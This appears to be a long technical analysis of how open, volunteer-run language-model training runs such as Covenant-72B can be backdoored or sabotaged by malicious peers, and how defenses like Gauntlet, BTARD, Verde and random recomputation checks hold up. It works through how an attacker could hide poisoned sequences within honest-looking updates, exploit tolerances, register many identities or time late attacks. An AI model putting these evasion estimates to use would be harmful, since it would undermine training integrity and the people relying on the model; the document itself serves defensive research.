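The sign is +1 if the update helps more on the assigned data and −1 if it helps more on the random data. A model usually improves most on text it has just seen, so a peer that follows its assignment should get +1 more often than −1. If it gets +1 in 70 percent of comparisons, μ settles around 0.4. A peer that ignores its assignment should get +1 about half the time, which leaves μ near zero. With γ = 0.9, μ would still fluctuate around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, so the validator needs many comparisons to tell the two peers apart.

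Gauntlet also runs cheaper checks on a larger group of peers. An update must arrive within a set time window and have the right format. Each peer also submits two weights from every tensor (block of weights) in its model, so that the validator can estimate how far the peer's copy has drifted from its own:

SyncScore = (average absolute difference between the weights) / α

In Templar-1B, every training step moved each weight up or down by α, so this score is roughly the number of steps by which the two copies differ. A peer fails if its score exceeds 3. Each failed check multiplies μ by 0.75, so five failures in a row reduce it to 24 percent of its previous value.

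A peer's final score is μ times its loss rating. The validator subtracts the lowest score in the group from each peer's score, squares the result, and divides the rewards in proportion to these squares. The Templar-1B run gave the 15 highest-scoring peers equal weight in the average and gave the rest none.

Lidin and colleagues designed the comparison of assigned and random data to catch copied and duplicate updates. A copied update should help most on the data assigned to the peer who computed it. They note that the assigned portions could overlap in Covenant-72B, which would make some copies harder to recognize. Their published simulations for Templar-1B covered only the loss rating, which correctly favored a peer that trained on twice as much data and penalized one that had fallen three rounds behind.

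### What a loss score can detect

The table shows what Gauntlet's two loss measurements should register for different kinds of peer, assuming enough comparisons to average out the noise.

| What the peer does | Loss on random data | Assigned compared with random |
|---|---|---|
| Trains as instructed | Falls | Helps more on assigned |
| Submits a reversed gradient | Rises | Hurts more on assigned |
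| Copies another peer's update | Falls | No difference |
| Trains only on other ordinary text | Falls | No difference |
| Adds a little triggered text to its assigned data | Falls | Helps more on assigned |

A loss score is well suited to detecting disruption, because the saboteur wants to raise the same loss that the validator measures. Its main weakness is the delay before a validator scores a given peer. If validators score five of 20 peers each round, a peer with a good record that turns malicious has a 42 percent chance of going unscored for three rounds. A saboteur can also submit updates that help less than they should. These would lower the peer's rating only if the difference stood out from the ordinary variation between peers.

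Neither measurement distinguishes the backdoor attack, in the last row of the table, from honest work. By the earlier estimate, an attacker can hide about 76 triggered sequences among the 5,760 in a Covenant-72B update. If these sequences replace ordinary text, the peer loses about 1.3 percent of its useful training, whereas the peer in the simulation needed twice as much data to stand out. Under Templar-1B's rules, the attacker could also train on the triggered sequences as well as all the assigned text. An attacker with spare hardware could add enough ordinary text to outrank the honest peers and get its update into the average.

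Hash assignment therefore does not limit a backdoor attacker to the share of poisoned text in the corpus when a loss score is the only check. The attacker has to include the assigned text but can choose the rest of the training data. *PoTS* (2025), a paper on detecting backdoors during training, reports a similar weakness in a method by Choi and others, which looks for unauthorized training data in weight updates and loss patterns but does not detect backdoor attacks.

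A validator can learn more by testing how the model behaves. In the experiments by Biswas and colleagues, described above, the attacker's adapter refused 43 to 93 percent of the test prompts on average, depending on the round, while honest adapters never averaged more than 10.1 percent. But these tests may miss a patient attacker.

Gauntlet also requires trust in the validator. Several validators jointly set the rewards in Templar-1B, but the one with the largest stake (tokens put up as a deposit) supplied the list of peers whose updates counted. An attacker who became the largest staker could fill that list with accomplices, regardless of their scores. *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), an analysis of nearly two years of staking and reward data, identifies takeover by whoever holds a majority of the stake as a weakness of the network.

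### Trying for a better assignment

The hash includes the peer's identity, so a new identity gets a new batch. If an attacker could register after learning r, they could try identities on their own computer until hash(r, i) gave a batch they liked. This might not take many tries, since Shumailov and colleagues' backdoor search needed only 300 candidates. The simplest remedy is to accept only identities registered before the group drew r. The group draws a new r at every step, so an identity that happens to get a useful batch at one step has no advantage at the next.

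An attacker could still register 300 identities in advance and use whichever received the best batch. To counter this, Gorbunov and colleagues require every identity to publish the hash of a correct gradient at every step. Peers ban an identity if it misses one hash or a check shows that a hash is wrong. Choosing among 300 batches would therefore take roughly the computing power of 300 peers, and somebody with that much hardware could attack a small run more directly.

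The waiting period for newcomers, mentioned earlier, lasts until they have passed T checks. Suppose an attacker with one machine divides its time between two names, computing honestly for the first with probability p and for the second with probability 1 − p. The expected number of names that become trusted is

pᵀ + (1 − p)ᵀ

With T = 10 and an even split, this is about 0.002, compared with 1 if the machine works for a single name. The waiting period also limits how often a banned attacker can return. Suppose n peers take part, k of them act as validators at each step, and attackers hold a share δ of the computing power. Earning trust then takes about T · n / (k(1 − δ)) steps. With 16 peers, two validators, attackers holding a fifth of the computing power, and T = 100, that is about 1,000 steps.

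Gorbunov and colleagues concede that an attacker willing to meet this requirement can keep coming back. Malicious validators can also approve one another's work without checking it and use the time they save to support more identities. The defense therefore requires the attackers' share of computing power to stay below a limit slightly under one half.

Gauntlet relies on money instead. It squares the scores, so a peer that exceeds the minimum score by ten times as much earns 100 times as much, while ten small peers together earn only ten times as much as one. An owner of ten graphics cards is therefore usually better off running them as one strong peer. Templar Research uses a similar rule in grail-v0, where one participant produced more than 7,000 answers in a six-minute window, compared with about 128 for a single graphics card running the standard software. Such rules deter people who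 want the reward from splitting their hardware among many peers, but a saboteur may not care about the reward.

Finally, a peer can stay silent whenever it doesn't want the batch it was assigned. Gorbunov and colleagues' rule would get it banned at once, whereas each failed check in Gauntlet reduces its μ by only a quarter. Staying silent is still a poor way to collect rare poisoned documents. With 250 of them in the Covenant-72B corpus, only about one update in 370 would include any, so a peer that waited for such a batch would lose its place in the average long before one arrived.

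## Recomputing volunteers' gradients

A validator who repeats a peer's computation can catch slightly poisoned updates that loss scores don't reveal. Repeating every computation would at least double the compute a run needs, so Gorbunov and colleagues' protocol, BTARD (Byzantine-Tolerant All-Reduce), checks a few randomly chosen peers at each step and bans those who cheated.

### One training step under BTARD

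1. Every peer computes a gradient on the examples its public seed selects, cuts it into n pieces and publishes a hash of each piece.
2. The peers exchange pieces. Each peer combines all the versions of its own piece by centered clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to everyone.
3. The peers draw their shared random number, which determines m validators and the m peers they will check.
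4. The peers update the model. While the others start on the next step, each validator recomputes one peer's gradient from the step just finished and compares the hashes.
5. A validator who finds a mismatch accuses the peer, and all the others repeat the disputed computation. If the published hash was wrong, they ban the accused and anyone who covered for it. If the hash was right, they ban the accuser.

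Under the last rule, attackers lose an identity each time they make a false accusation, so they can hold up training this way only a limited number of times. The rule does not stop malicious validators from approving one another's work without checking it.

Some offenses are visible to only one peer, for example when an attacker refuses to send that peer its piece. The victim has no proof to show the others, so BTARD lets any peer expel another by leaving along with it. A minority of attackers can't gain from abusing this. If one of 7 attackers among 16 peers expels an honest peer, 6 attackers remain among 14 peers, which is a slightly smaller share.

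The recomputation check comes too late to keep a bad update out of the model. It only stops the sender from submitting more, so BTARD relies on clipping to limit the harm each bad update does.

### Seven attackers among sixteen peers

Gorbunov and colleagues first tested BTARD on ResNet-18, an image classifier, which 16 peers trained on CIFAR-10. Seven of the peers were malicious. These seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked together at every step until the others banned them. The six attacks were reversed gradients, large vectors in a shared random direction, gradients computed from wrong labels, gradients that were 1,000 steps old, inner product manipulation, and the attack from "A Little Is Enough". A length check would immediately catch the first two, which were multiplied by 1,000, but the researchers used that scale to test whether clipping alone could handle them.

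With a strict clipping limit, one validator per step was enough against every attack except "A Little Is Enough", which required two. The peers usually banned all seven attackers within 150 steps, and the model quickly regained its earlier accuracy. Two validators among 16 peers use one eighth of the group's computing power. The strict limit lowered final accuracy by 0.6 percent when nobody attacked. The coordinate-wise median, the geometric median and centered clipping on a trusted server all failed against most of the attacks.

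In another test, the attackers attacked only every tenth step. They lasted about ten times as long but did less damage at any one time. A single validator was enough to defeat all the attacks.

The second model was ALBERT-large, a language model trained on Wikipedia text, again with 7 malicious machines out of 16 but only one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but it returned to its earlier level much faster than training from scratch would have. Gorbunov and colleagues left out inner product manipulation and "A Little Is Enough" because attackers must first compute the honest machines' average gradient, which is hard to do efficiently over a real network, so the attack that required a second validator on the image classifier remains untested on a language model. In tests with 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, and four validators, BTARD again coped with the two attacks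 that had harmed ALBERT most, though they ran each test only once.

None of the six attacks tested plants a backdoor. A recomputation check should expose a backdoored update as reliably as a reversed gradient, because both change the hash. But the experiments measured success by whether accuracy recovered, and accuracy looks normal even when the model has a working backdoor. The important measure for a backdoor is how many bad updates the attacker can submit before being banned.

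### The odds in the validator lottery

Suppose there are 2 validators per step and 9 of the 16 peers are honest. The lottery picks a given attacker for checking with probability 2/16. The validator is equally likely to be any of the other 15 peers, of whom 9 are honest, so the chance of catching one bad update is

2/16 × 9/15 = 0.075

After k bad updates, the chance that the peers have banned the attacker is

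1 − (1 − 0.075)ᵏ

| Bad updates | 1 | 4 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of a ban | 7.5% | 27% | 54% | 86% | 98% |

(Using 9/16 instead of 9/15, as if a peer could be its own validator, gives 7 percent for one bad update and 97 percent for fifty.)

The formula assumes that the draws are independent, that honest validators always finish their checks, and that they find a mismatch if and only if the peer cheated. It also keeps the number of attackers fixed, but each ban makes the remaining attackers more likely to face an honest validator. By similar arithmetic, if all seven cheat at every step and there is only one validator, banning them all should take about 37 steps on average. Gorbunov and colleagues usually saw the last ban within 150 steps, which is consistent with this estimate.

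Attackers can also take turns. With two validators, if the seven attackers submit one bad update at a time until all of them have been removed, they can expect to submit about 62 bad updates in total. After that, they would have to earn the group's trust again under new names.

### Few large steps or many small ones

Without random checks, a patient attacker could stay within the clipping limit and push the model in one direction indefinitely. Clipping is also needed, because an attacker willing to be banned could otherwise wreck the model with a single enormous update. Dolatabadi and colleagues reject random checks for training in stages because some attacks do their damage within a few steps. Clipping can't limit the damage in this kind of training, because the machines don't average their signals.

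BTARD combines clipping with the lottery. If τ is the clipping limit, b attackers among n peers can shift each piece of the gradient by at most τ · b/n per step. Clipping forces an attacker to spread the attack over many steps, and the lottery makes it unlikely that the attacker will stay in the run that long. The seven attackers' 62 updates could shift a piece by a total of at most 62τ/16, or about 3.9τ, before the step size is applied. Robust aggregation alone does not limit the total shift in this way.

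This protects a run better the more bad updates an attacker needs. Disruption usually takes continued effort, since the model recovers once only honest peers are training it. The backdoor in the earlier two-weight example, which took about 1,000 rounds, would have practically no chance of succeeding. In the experiment by Seddik and colleagues, random checks largely suppressed a backdoor that relied on poisoned batches throughout training.

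A backdoor that needs only a few bad updates could go undetected. By the earlier estimates for Covenant-72B, an attacker could hide about 76 sequences in each update and would need 250 poisoned documents for a backdoor. An attacker who placed one document in each update would need 250 bad updates. If Covenant-72B had used a lottery with the odds above, this attacker's chance of going undetected would have been about three in a billion. But an attacker who packed 76 documents into each update would need only four bad updates and would have a 73 percent chance of going undetected. Clipping wouldn't help, because these updates wouldn't be longer than honest ones.

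To have a 95 percent chance of catching this attacker, the organizers would need about a 53 percent chance of catching each bad update. They would have to check more than half of all updates, even if every validator were honest.

The number of documents in this calculation comes from experiments that scattered them throughout the training data. Four concentrated doses may work less well, or their effect may fade before release if the attacker delivers them early. The calculation still suggests that fifty steps is the wrong measure for a backdoor. The lottery also doesn't protect against corpus poisoning, since a validator who trains on the same poisoned text gets the same gradient.

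### Why honest computers disagree

Comparing hashes only works if honest peers get exactly the same numbers, because changing a single bit produces a completely different hash. All 16 machines in the main ALBERT test had the same graphics card, Nvidia's T4, but volunteers own many different cards.

Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so the order of additions can change a sum. *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in FP16, a 16-bit number format. Adding 65,504 and −65,504 and then 1 gives 1. Adding −65,504 and 1 first gives −65,503, which FP16 must round to −65,504, so adding 65,504 then gives 0.

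A graphics card divides a long sum among thousands of parallel threads. Cards with different numbers of processing units divide the work differently, and delays in fetching data from memory can also change the order of the additions (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024, *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*). Badash and colleagues multiplied the same two lists of four numbers on two Nvidia cards and got 0 on an L40S but 0.0020 on an A100.

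These differences add up over a training run. Srivastava and colleagues could get identical models by training repeatedly on the same type of card, but different types produced different models even with the same data, data order and random seed.

In a BTARD run with mixed hardware, an honest validator would sooner or later accuse an honest peer whose card produced a different hash. All the other peers would then repeat the computation. Those with the same card as the accused would find the hash correct and ban the accuser, while those with the validator's card would ban the accused. The group would split even without an attacker. Organizers could pair peers with validators that own the same card, but then a malicious peer with a rare card might be checked only by its accomplices.

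### How much room a tolerance leaves

Validators could instead accept any gradient close enough to their own. *Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) studied this in a related setting, where a protected part of a processor checks gradients from an untrusted graphics card. The training method adds noise to protect people's privacy, and a company might cheat by leaving out the noise to get a more accurate model.

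The two devices' results nearly always agreed closely, but on a few honest steps they differed by about ten times as much as usual. A tolerance set for ordinary steps would stop honest runs, while one wide enough for the exceptions would let a cheater deviate by that larger amount at every step. Ge and colleagues therefore add up the differences found in all checks, including permitted ones, and stop training if the total gets too high. An unusually large difference triggers a second check at higher precision, and the number of second checks is also limited.

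This limits the attacker's room for maneuver but doesn't remove it. With the settings for GPT-2, a small language model, there is a 95 percent probability that the hidden deviations over a whole run could add up to no more than 9.5 updates of the maximum permitted length. In another example, the attacker makes 40 full-sized changes and the verifier checks a tenth of the steps. The chance of detection is 98.5 percent if the verifier tolerates no deviation, and 95.8 percent if the tolerance lets the attacker hide the equivalent of 10 changes.

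Ge and colleagues also decided to tolerate up to about 50 manipulated steps, because these barely improved accuracy in the attacks they tried. That makes sense if the manipulator is a company that wants a more accurate model, and Ge and colleagues don't extend the claim to other goals. But 50 steps could be enough to plant a backdoor.

For Covenant-72B, an estimated 76 hidden sequences would shift an update by about as much as its ordinary noise. If validators tolerated a difference of a tenth of that noise, an attacker could poison roughly 7 sequences per update and pass every individual check. Delivering 250 documents would then take 36 updates, and only something like Ge and colleagues' running total could reveal the pattern.

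Setting a tolerance for each operation, such as a single matrix multiplication, leaves an attacker less room to alter the computation than setting one for the finished result. In *TAO*, Yao, Su and colleagues (2025) measured how much the result of each operation differs across four types of graphics card. For language models, their measured limits were 100 to 1,000 times tighter than the worst-case limits allowed by the rules of rounding. Attackers who tried to change a model's output without exceeding the limits succeeded up to 2.4 percent of the time under the worst-case limits and never under the measured ones. The experiments ran finished models, and the zero success rate doesn't carry over to training, where an attacker can add up small deviations over thousands of steps. Badash and colleagues make a similar complaint about tolerances in general, saying nobody has shown that a "small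 enough" difference stays harmless when an attacker chooses it.

### Making the arithmetic match

Srivastava and colleagues avoid tolerances by removing the differences between cards. The trainer calculates with more digits than the model needs and rounds after every layer. Two cards usually differ only in the last digits, which rounding removes. Rounding can fail to remove the difference when a value is close to a rounding boundary. If one card gets 0.4999 and the other 0.5001, for example, rounding to whole numbers gives 0 and 1. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded such values, and an auditor who repeats the training rounds them the same way.

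This produced identical models on three types of Nvidia card, for both an image classifier and a 117-million-parameter version of GPT-2. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. A client needs only one honest auditor. If the auditor's final weights differ from the trainer's, the two compare hashes of their saved checkpoints and use binary search to find where they first diverged. For a run with 5,500 checkpoints, this takes about 13 comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only the disputed stretch.

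The main overhead is the log, which takes about 20 megabytes per 512-token step for GPT-2, although the auditor needs only about 21 of its entries. An update in Covenant-72B covered about 11.8 million tokens. If the log grows in proportion to the number of tokens, an update of that size would need about 460 gigabytes, even for a model as small as GPT-2.

A dishonest trainer who knows which card the auditor uses could also falsify the log by choosing roundings that suit it. With 21 free choices, a single step has about two million possible versions. Srivastava and colleagues argue that this can't plant an arbitrary backdoor, because the trainer still has to use the right data, and that rounding changes the model much less than shuffling the data does. The comparison with shuffling is less reassuring than it seems, because Shumailov and colleagues planted backdoors by choosing the order of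 genuine data. Rounding gives an attacker far less control over the model, but Srivastava and colleagues acknowledge that its effects need more study.

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), a system from the company Gensyn, fixes the order of additions instead, so there is nothing to log. Its software library, RepOps, lets a card work on different entries of a matrix in parallel but makes it add the terms of each entry in sequence. With RepOps, training a Llama model with one billion parameters took 67 percent longer on an A100 and 374 percent longer on a T4. RepOps also supports only 32-bit arithmetic and one card per participant, whereas each peer in Covenant-72B used at least eight cards.

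Verde gives the same task to two or more trainers and compares the results. If the results differ, a referee finds the first training step on which the trainers disagree, then the first operation within that step on which they disagree, and repeats only that operation. This takes about a hundredth of the computing resources needed to run the model. The trainers must repeat part of their work to supply the intermediate hashes, but with 20 checkpoints at each level of the search, this is less than 6 percent of the training. The referee always reaches the right result if at least one trainer is honest.

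If a volunteer run gave every batch to two random peers, with 7 attackers among 16 as before, an attacker's partner would be honest with probability 9/15. A single bad update would therefore lead to a dispute 60 percent of the time, compared with 7.5 percent in the lottery. However, the checking would use half of the group's computing power instead of an eighth. Attackers who learn that they are working on the same batch can also agree on the same false result, and behave honestly whenever they have a different partner. BTARD prevents this by drawing the validators only after everyone has published their hashes.

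The system by Badash and colleagues leaves the trainer's work unchanged. It reproduces an Nvidia graphics card's matrix multiplications bit for bit on an ordinary processor, as long as the checker knows which card did the original work. The system succeeded in every test on three generations of cards. But ordinary processors are much slower. In Ge and colleagues' language-model experiments, training entirely on one took 8 to 9 times as long as training on graphics cards. Exact reproduction therefore seems better suited to settling a dispute over one operation than to repeating a peer's whole update.

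### Checking long local runs

BTARD checks one gradient at a time, while a pseudo-gradient covers many local steps. In DiLoCo, a widely used method based on pseudo-gradients, the number of local steps, H, is adjustable. According to *Prime Collective Communications Library* (2025), DiLoCo with H = 1 is roughly the same as ordinary data-parallel training, while larger values reduce communication but slow down learning. A larger H also lengthens the computation that a validator has to repeat.

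The share of computing power spent on checks need not change. A validator in Covenant-72B could skip one of its own rounds of 30 local steps to repeat another peer's, so 2 validators among 16 peers would still use an eighth of the computing power. Getting the other peer's starting point is harder, because it includes the running averages kept by Adam, a standard optimizer. Arun and colleagues note that these averages take up twice as much space as the weights. For 72 billion parameters at four bytes each, that is 576 gigabytes. Downloading it over a connection of one gigabit per second would take about 77 minutes, nearly four times as long as the 20 minutes of training the validator would check.

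Peers could restart these averages from zero in every round, which would remove the download but might make training less efficient. They could also publish a hash of their state after every local step, so that a validator could repeat just one step, chosen at random. Arun and colleagues needed about 15 seconds to hash the weights and averages of a model with 8 billion parameters on an Apple M3 chip. At that speed, hashing those of a model with 72 billion parameters would take over two minutes, while a local step in Covenant-72B took about 40 seconds.

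Checking one step out of 30 also weakens the lottery. An attacker who cheats in only one local step would escape 29 out of 30 such checks, so the chance of catching a bad update would fall from 7.5 to 0.25 percent. Verde's search doesn't solve this problem, because it starts only after two parties have reached different results, and somebody has to repeat the whole local run to find out whether the results differ.

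## Whether honest training erases a planted backdoor

A few bad updates can get past random checks before the group bans the attacker. A backdoor planted this way helps the attacker only if it still works when the organizers release the model, and honest updates may weaken it before then. How much this protects the model depends on how quickly the backdoor fades and whether the attacker can keep renewing it.

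### How long a backdoor lasts

Suppose a backdoor depends on one weight, which the attacker has raised from 0 to 1. If the weight also affects the model's output on ordinary inputs, honest volunteers' gradients will eventually pull it back toward 0, even though the volunteers know nothing about the backdoor. If it hardly affects those outputs, it may stay near 1 for a long time.

Zhang, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Neurotoxin*, used this difference to make backdoors last longer, by confining them to weights that honest updates barely change. They measured a backdoor's lifespan as the number of rounds after the attacker leaves during which it works at least half the time. Ten devices took part in each round, at most one of them malicious, and the server limited the length of every update.

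| Task | Lifespan of ordinary backdoor | Lifespan with Neurotoxin |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting the next word in Reddit posts | 11 rounds | 67 rounds |
| Classifying CIFAR-10 photographs | 116 rounds | 279 rounds |
| Classifying CIFAR-100 photographs | 943 rounds | 1,723 rounds |

In the Reddit test, the attacker took part in 40 rounds. Staying for 100 rounds extended the two lifespans to 55 and 235 rounds.

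The ordinary backdoor lasted eight times as long on CIFAR-100 as on CIFAR-10. CIFAR-100 has ten times as many classes, so each honest device held fewer images that contradicted the backdoor. When the attacker used photographs of Southwest Airlines planes, which honest devices almost never had, the backdoor on CIFAR-100 faded too slowly for Zhang and colleagues to measure its lifespan. A nonsense trigger in an open run would have the same advantage, because honest volunteers' data would almost never contain it.

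Adding a little noise to the updates shortened the lifespan of an ordinary Reddit backdoor from 17 rounds to 13, and of a Neurotoxin backdoor from 70 to 41. Another defense, which changes only the weights with the largest combined updates, weakened Neurotoxin but didn't stop it. Covenant-72B's compression looks similar but probably protects less, because each peer picks the largest entries of its own update.

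Neurotoxin made little difference on GPT-2, a language model with 120 million parameters, because the ordinary backdoor already lasted. Zhang and colleagues conclude that backdoors are harder to erase from larger models. But their tests differed in timing as well as model size, since the attack on GPT-2 began in round 0 and the attack on the smaller word predictor began in round 2,000.

### Injection steps and absorption steps

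Seddik and colleagues describe the contest between attackers and honest trainers with a Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. The model's owner picks one trainer at each step. The trainer is malicious with probability p and honest with probability q = 1 − p. Two numbers describe the backdoor:

- τ is the number of malicious steps needed to make it work.
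- π, the absorption lifespan, is the number of honest steps in a row that a working backdoor can survive. One more honest step, and it stops working.

The chain counts malicious steps until the backdoor works, then counts honest steps since the last malicious one. A single malicious step restores a fading backdoor to full strength.

Seddik and colleagues consider two extremes for what an honest step does to an unfinished backdoor. In the preserving case it does nothing, so the attackers simply wait for their next turn. In the resetting case it erases all their progress, so they need τ turns in a row. The expected number of steps to build a backdoor from nothing is

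preserving: τ / p

resetting: (1 − p^τ) / (q · p^τ)

Once the backdoor works, the honest trainers need π + 1 steps in a row to disable it. On average this takes

t_A = (1 − q^(π+1)) / (p · q^(π+1))

steps. The backdoor is then one malicious step short of working again. In the preserving case, the attackers get that step after 1/p steps on average. In the resetting case, they succeed immediately with probability p and otherwise have to start over, which gives an average of 1/p^τ steps. If t_R is this return time, the share of time during which the backdoor works is, in the long run,

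t_A / (t_A + t_R)

Suppose 10 percent of selections are malicious, the backdoor takes ten steps to build, and π is 5. The honest trainers need six steps in a row, which takes them 8.8 steps on average. In the preserving case, the attackers then need 10 steps to revive the backdoor, so it works 8.8/18.8 = 46.9 percent of the time. In the resetting case they need 10 billion steps, and the backdoor works about a billionth of the time. (The paper's table of results gives 11.1 billion, which is the time to build the backdoor from nothing, but its percentages agree with the shorter return time.)

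The formula for the preserving case simplifies to 1 − q^(π+1), the probability that at least one of the last π + 1 trainers was malicious. This probability doesn't depend on τ, but in the resetting case τ has a very large effect, as the table shows for the case where 10 percent of selections are malicious.

| Steps to build (τ) | Honest steps survived (π) | Works, preserving case | Works, resetting case |
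|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 46.9% | Almost never |
| 5 | 10 | 68.6% | 0.02% |
| 2 | 27 | 95% | 64% |

The last row uses the values that Seddik and colleagues estimated from their experiment on an image classifier. With these values, honest training offers little protection in either case. If only 1 percent of selections were malicious, the backdoor would work much less often: 25 percent of the time in the preserving case and 0.3 percent in the resetting case.

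Real training lies between the two extremes, and language models seem closer to the one where clean training preserves the backdoor. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained a model on poisoned batches at every step, every second step or every fifth step. For a given share of poisoned text per batch, the model needed the same number of poisoned examples to learn the backdoor at all three frequencies. It would have needed more at the lower frequencies if the clean batches in between had erased its progress.

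### The image classifier experiment

In the experiment described earlier, half the trainers of a ResNet-18 classifier were malicious. After 10,000 steps, the backdoor worked 99.5 percent of the time without checks and 7.2 percent of the time when a tenth of the steps were checked. The chain predicts the first result, since 28 honest steps in a row almost never happen when half the trainers are malicious. Some of the 7.2 percent may be ordinary error, because Seddik and colleagues measured a rate slightly above zero even when every trainer was honest. The checks added less than 3 percent to the training time.

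The checks work mainly by penalizing trainers who are caught. The checker inspects 10 percent of updates and catches 90 percent of the malicious ones it inspects, so it directly stops only 9 percent of malicious updates. But each time it catches a trainer, the owner multiplies that trainer's chance of selection by 0.8. If the run continued forever, the malicious trainers' share of the work would fall to zero.

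It's not clear that 10,000 steps are enough for this. By a rough calculation from the stated settings, the checker would catch each malicious trainer five or six times during the run, leaving the malicious half with about a fifth of the steps. With τ = 2 and π = 27, the chain then predicts that the backdoor works about 99 percent of the time, even in the resetting case. The measured 7.2 percent would fit much better if each catch reduced the weight of all the malicious trainers, but a real owner couldn't do that without already knowing who they were. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a backdoor fades once attackers have lost nearly all their influence, but weaker evidence that this penalty removes their influence so quickly.

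Seddik and colleagues also simulated the checker, taking its detection rate from *PoTS*. *PoTS* tested its method, Proof-of-Training-Steps, on batches that were at least 10 percent poisoned. But by the earlier estimate for Covenant-72B, a patient attacker would poison at most 1.3 percent of an update. The simulation also includes no false accusations, so honest trainers never lose work over differences in how their hardware rounds numbers.

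In an open run, a penalized trainer can return under a new name. The penalty would still be effective only if newcomers started with very little weight, as they do under the waiting period that Gorbunov and colleagues proposed.

### How fast language models lose a backdoor

In the classifier, 28 honest steps lowered the backdoor's success rate below one half. Souly and colleagues found a much slower decline in Pythia, a language model with 6.9 billion parameters. They took a copy that had completed 142,000 of its 143,000 training steps, trained it on five batches of poisoned text in which a trigger switched the language from English to German, and then finished the training on clean text. The attack success rate fell roughly with the logarithm of the number of clean steps, so going from 100 to 1,000 steps lowered it about as much as going from 10 to 100. The attack was still somewhat successful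 when training ended.

A success rate that halves in 27 steps loses about 2.5 percent of its remaining value per step. At that pace, nothing measurable would be left after 1,000 steps. Part of the difference may come from the learning rate, which sets how far each step moves the weights. The learning rate was at its lowest at the end of Pythia's training, so clean text could change the weights little. But the backdoor also faded slowly in other tests that began halfway through training and included at least 1,700 clean steps.

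Those tests also cast doubt on the idea of a single absorption lifespan. Souly and colleagues planted the same backdoor with three different mixtures of clean and poisoned text. All three worked almost perfectly at first, then faded at different speeds. One faded faster than another early on but was the stronger of the two after 3,000 steps.

Clean training even helped the attacker in one way. Immediately after the poisoning, the Pythia model sometimes switched to German after strings that only resembled the trigger, which might have exposed the backdoor. These false activations soon stopped during clean training, while the real trigger kept much of its effect. An attacker who poisons the run early therefore risks a weaker backdoor, but testers are less likely to find it by accident.

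These tests cover little training by the standards of an open run. The last 1,000 steps of Pythia's training used about 2.1 billion tokens, and Covenant-72B processed that many in about 10 of its 5,500 rounds. The tests therefore don't show whether a backdoor planted halfway through such a run would survive to the end without help. It might not, since when Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the beginning of a fine-tuning run, 100,000 clean examples afterwards reduced the attack success rate almost to zero.

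### Many volunteers in every round

The chain assumes one trainer per step, so a chance sequence of honest trainers can erase a backdoor without interference. If each of the 17 or so updates in a Covenant-72B round had a 10 percent chance of being malicious, about 83 percent of rounds would include at least one malicious update, and six clean rounds in a row would be extremely rare. However, each malicious update would make up only about a seventeenth of the average.

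A rough way to adapt the model is to let the two effects add up. Suppose a round with only malicious updates brings the backdoor 1/τ of the way to working, and a round with only honest updates removes 1/(π + 1) of a working backdoor. If attackers supply a share δ of every average, they gain ground when

δ / τ > (1 − δ) / (π + 1)

With the classifier's values of 2 and 27, the attackers need a share of more than 6.7 percent of the average. One peer among 17 has 5.9 percent, so a lone attacker would narrowly fail. If erasing the backdoor took 1,000 honest rounds instead of 28, a share of 0.2 percent would be enough.

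Effects in real networks don't add up this neatly. The classifier's attackers also poisoned their batches heavily, while an attacker who hides in the ordinary noise between updates would make slower progress and need a larger share. Still, the result depends a lot on how fast honest training erases a backdoor, and nobody has measured this over a whole training run of a large language model.

### Keeping the end date secret

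The chain also relies on the secret end date, which keeps attackers from saving their poisoning for the last few steps. The secrecy matters most against attackers who expect to be banned after a few bad updates, because anyone who can poison unnoticed can continue until the run stops.

The organizers of a public run can hardly hide how much training is left. In Covenant-72B, the peers ran the optimizer themselves, so they had to know the learning rate. Lidin and colleagues lowered it to a tenth of its peak over the main phase, so peers could tell roughly how far the run had progressed. The team then switched from web text to a mixture that included instructions, code and mathematics for the final phase, which covered about 14.2 billion tokens, or roughly 71 rounds. A peer who noticed the new data would have known that the run had about a day left.

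Lidin and colleagues lengthened the schedule partway through by holding the learning rate constant for 13,500 local steps, which postponed the end by almost a week. An attacker relying on the original schedule would have struck too early, but the same peers could see that the learning rate had stopped falling.

A falling learning rate makes late attacks harder, because each poisoned example moves the weights less. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned a Llama model with 8 billion parameters at a constant learning rate, 100 or more poisoned examples at the end of training were very effective. When the rate fell steadily toward zero, late poisoning was much less effective. Late attacks may still work during pretraining, since Pythia learned the language-switching backdoor from about four fully poisoned batches even at its lowest learning rate.

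Organizers can prevent strangers from submitting the final update by doing the last part of the training themselves, as the makers of Covenant-72B did for the chat version. This precaution is useful, but it may not remove a backdoor planted earlier. *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training* (Zhan, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) reports a test in which clean fine-tuning weakened a backdoor without removing it.

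The offline training also protects only the chat version. Lidin and colleagues published the base model from the end of the open run, along with earlier checkpoints. Anyone who builds on an earlier checkpoint gets any backdoor it contains, even if later honest updates erased that backdoor from the final model.

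## Poisoned text in the shared corpus

The defenses described so far are meant to detect volunteers who do something wrong. Corpus poisoning may not involve any such volunteer, because honest peers train on the malicious text as the project instructed.

### 250 documents among 70 honest peers

Suppose the main training data of Covenant-72B, about 532 million sequences, had included 250 poisoned documents of one sequence each. Suppose also that the 70 known participants were all honest and did equal shares of the work. Hash assignment would then have given each peer 250/70 ≈ 3.6 poisoned sequences on average, among 7.6 million ordinary ones. The chance that a given peer received none is

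(1 − 1/70)²⁵⁰ ≈ 0.027

so about two of the 70 peers would have escaped, while the unluckiest would have received eight or nine. Each peer would have submitted about 1,300 updates, of which three or four contained a single poisoned sequence. Organizers who somehow knew which updates these were, and banned everyone who sent one, would have banned about 68 honest peers and no attacker.

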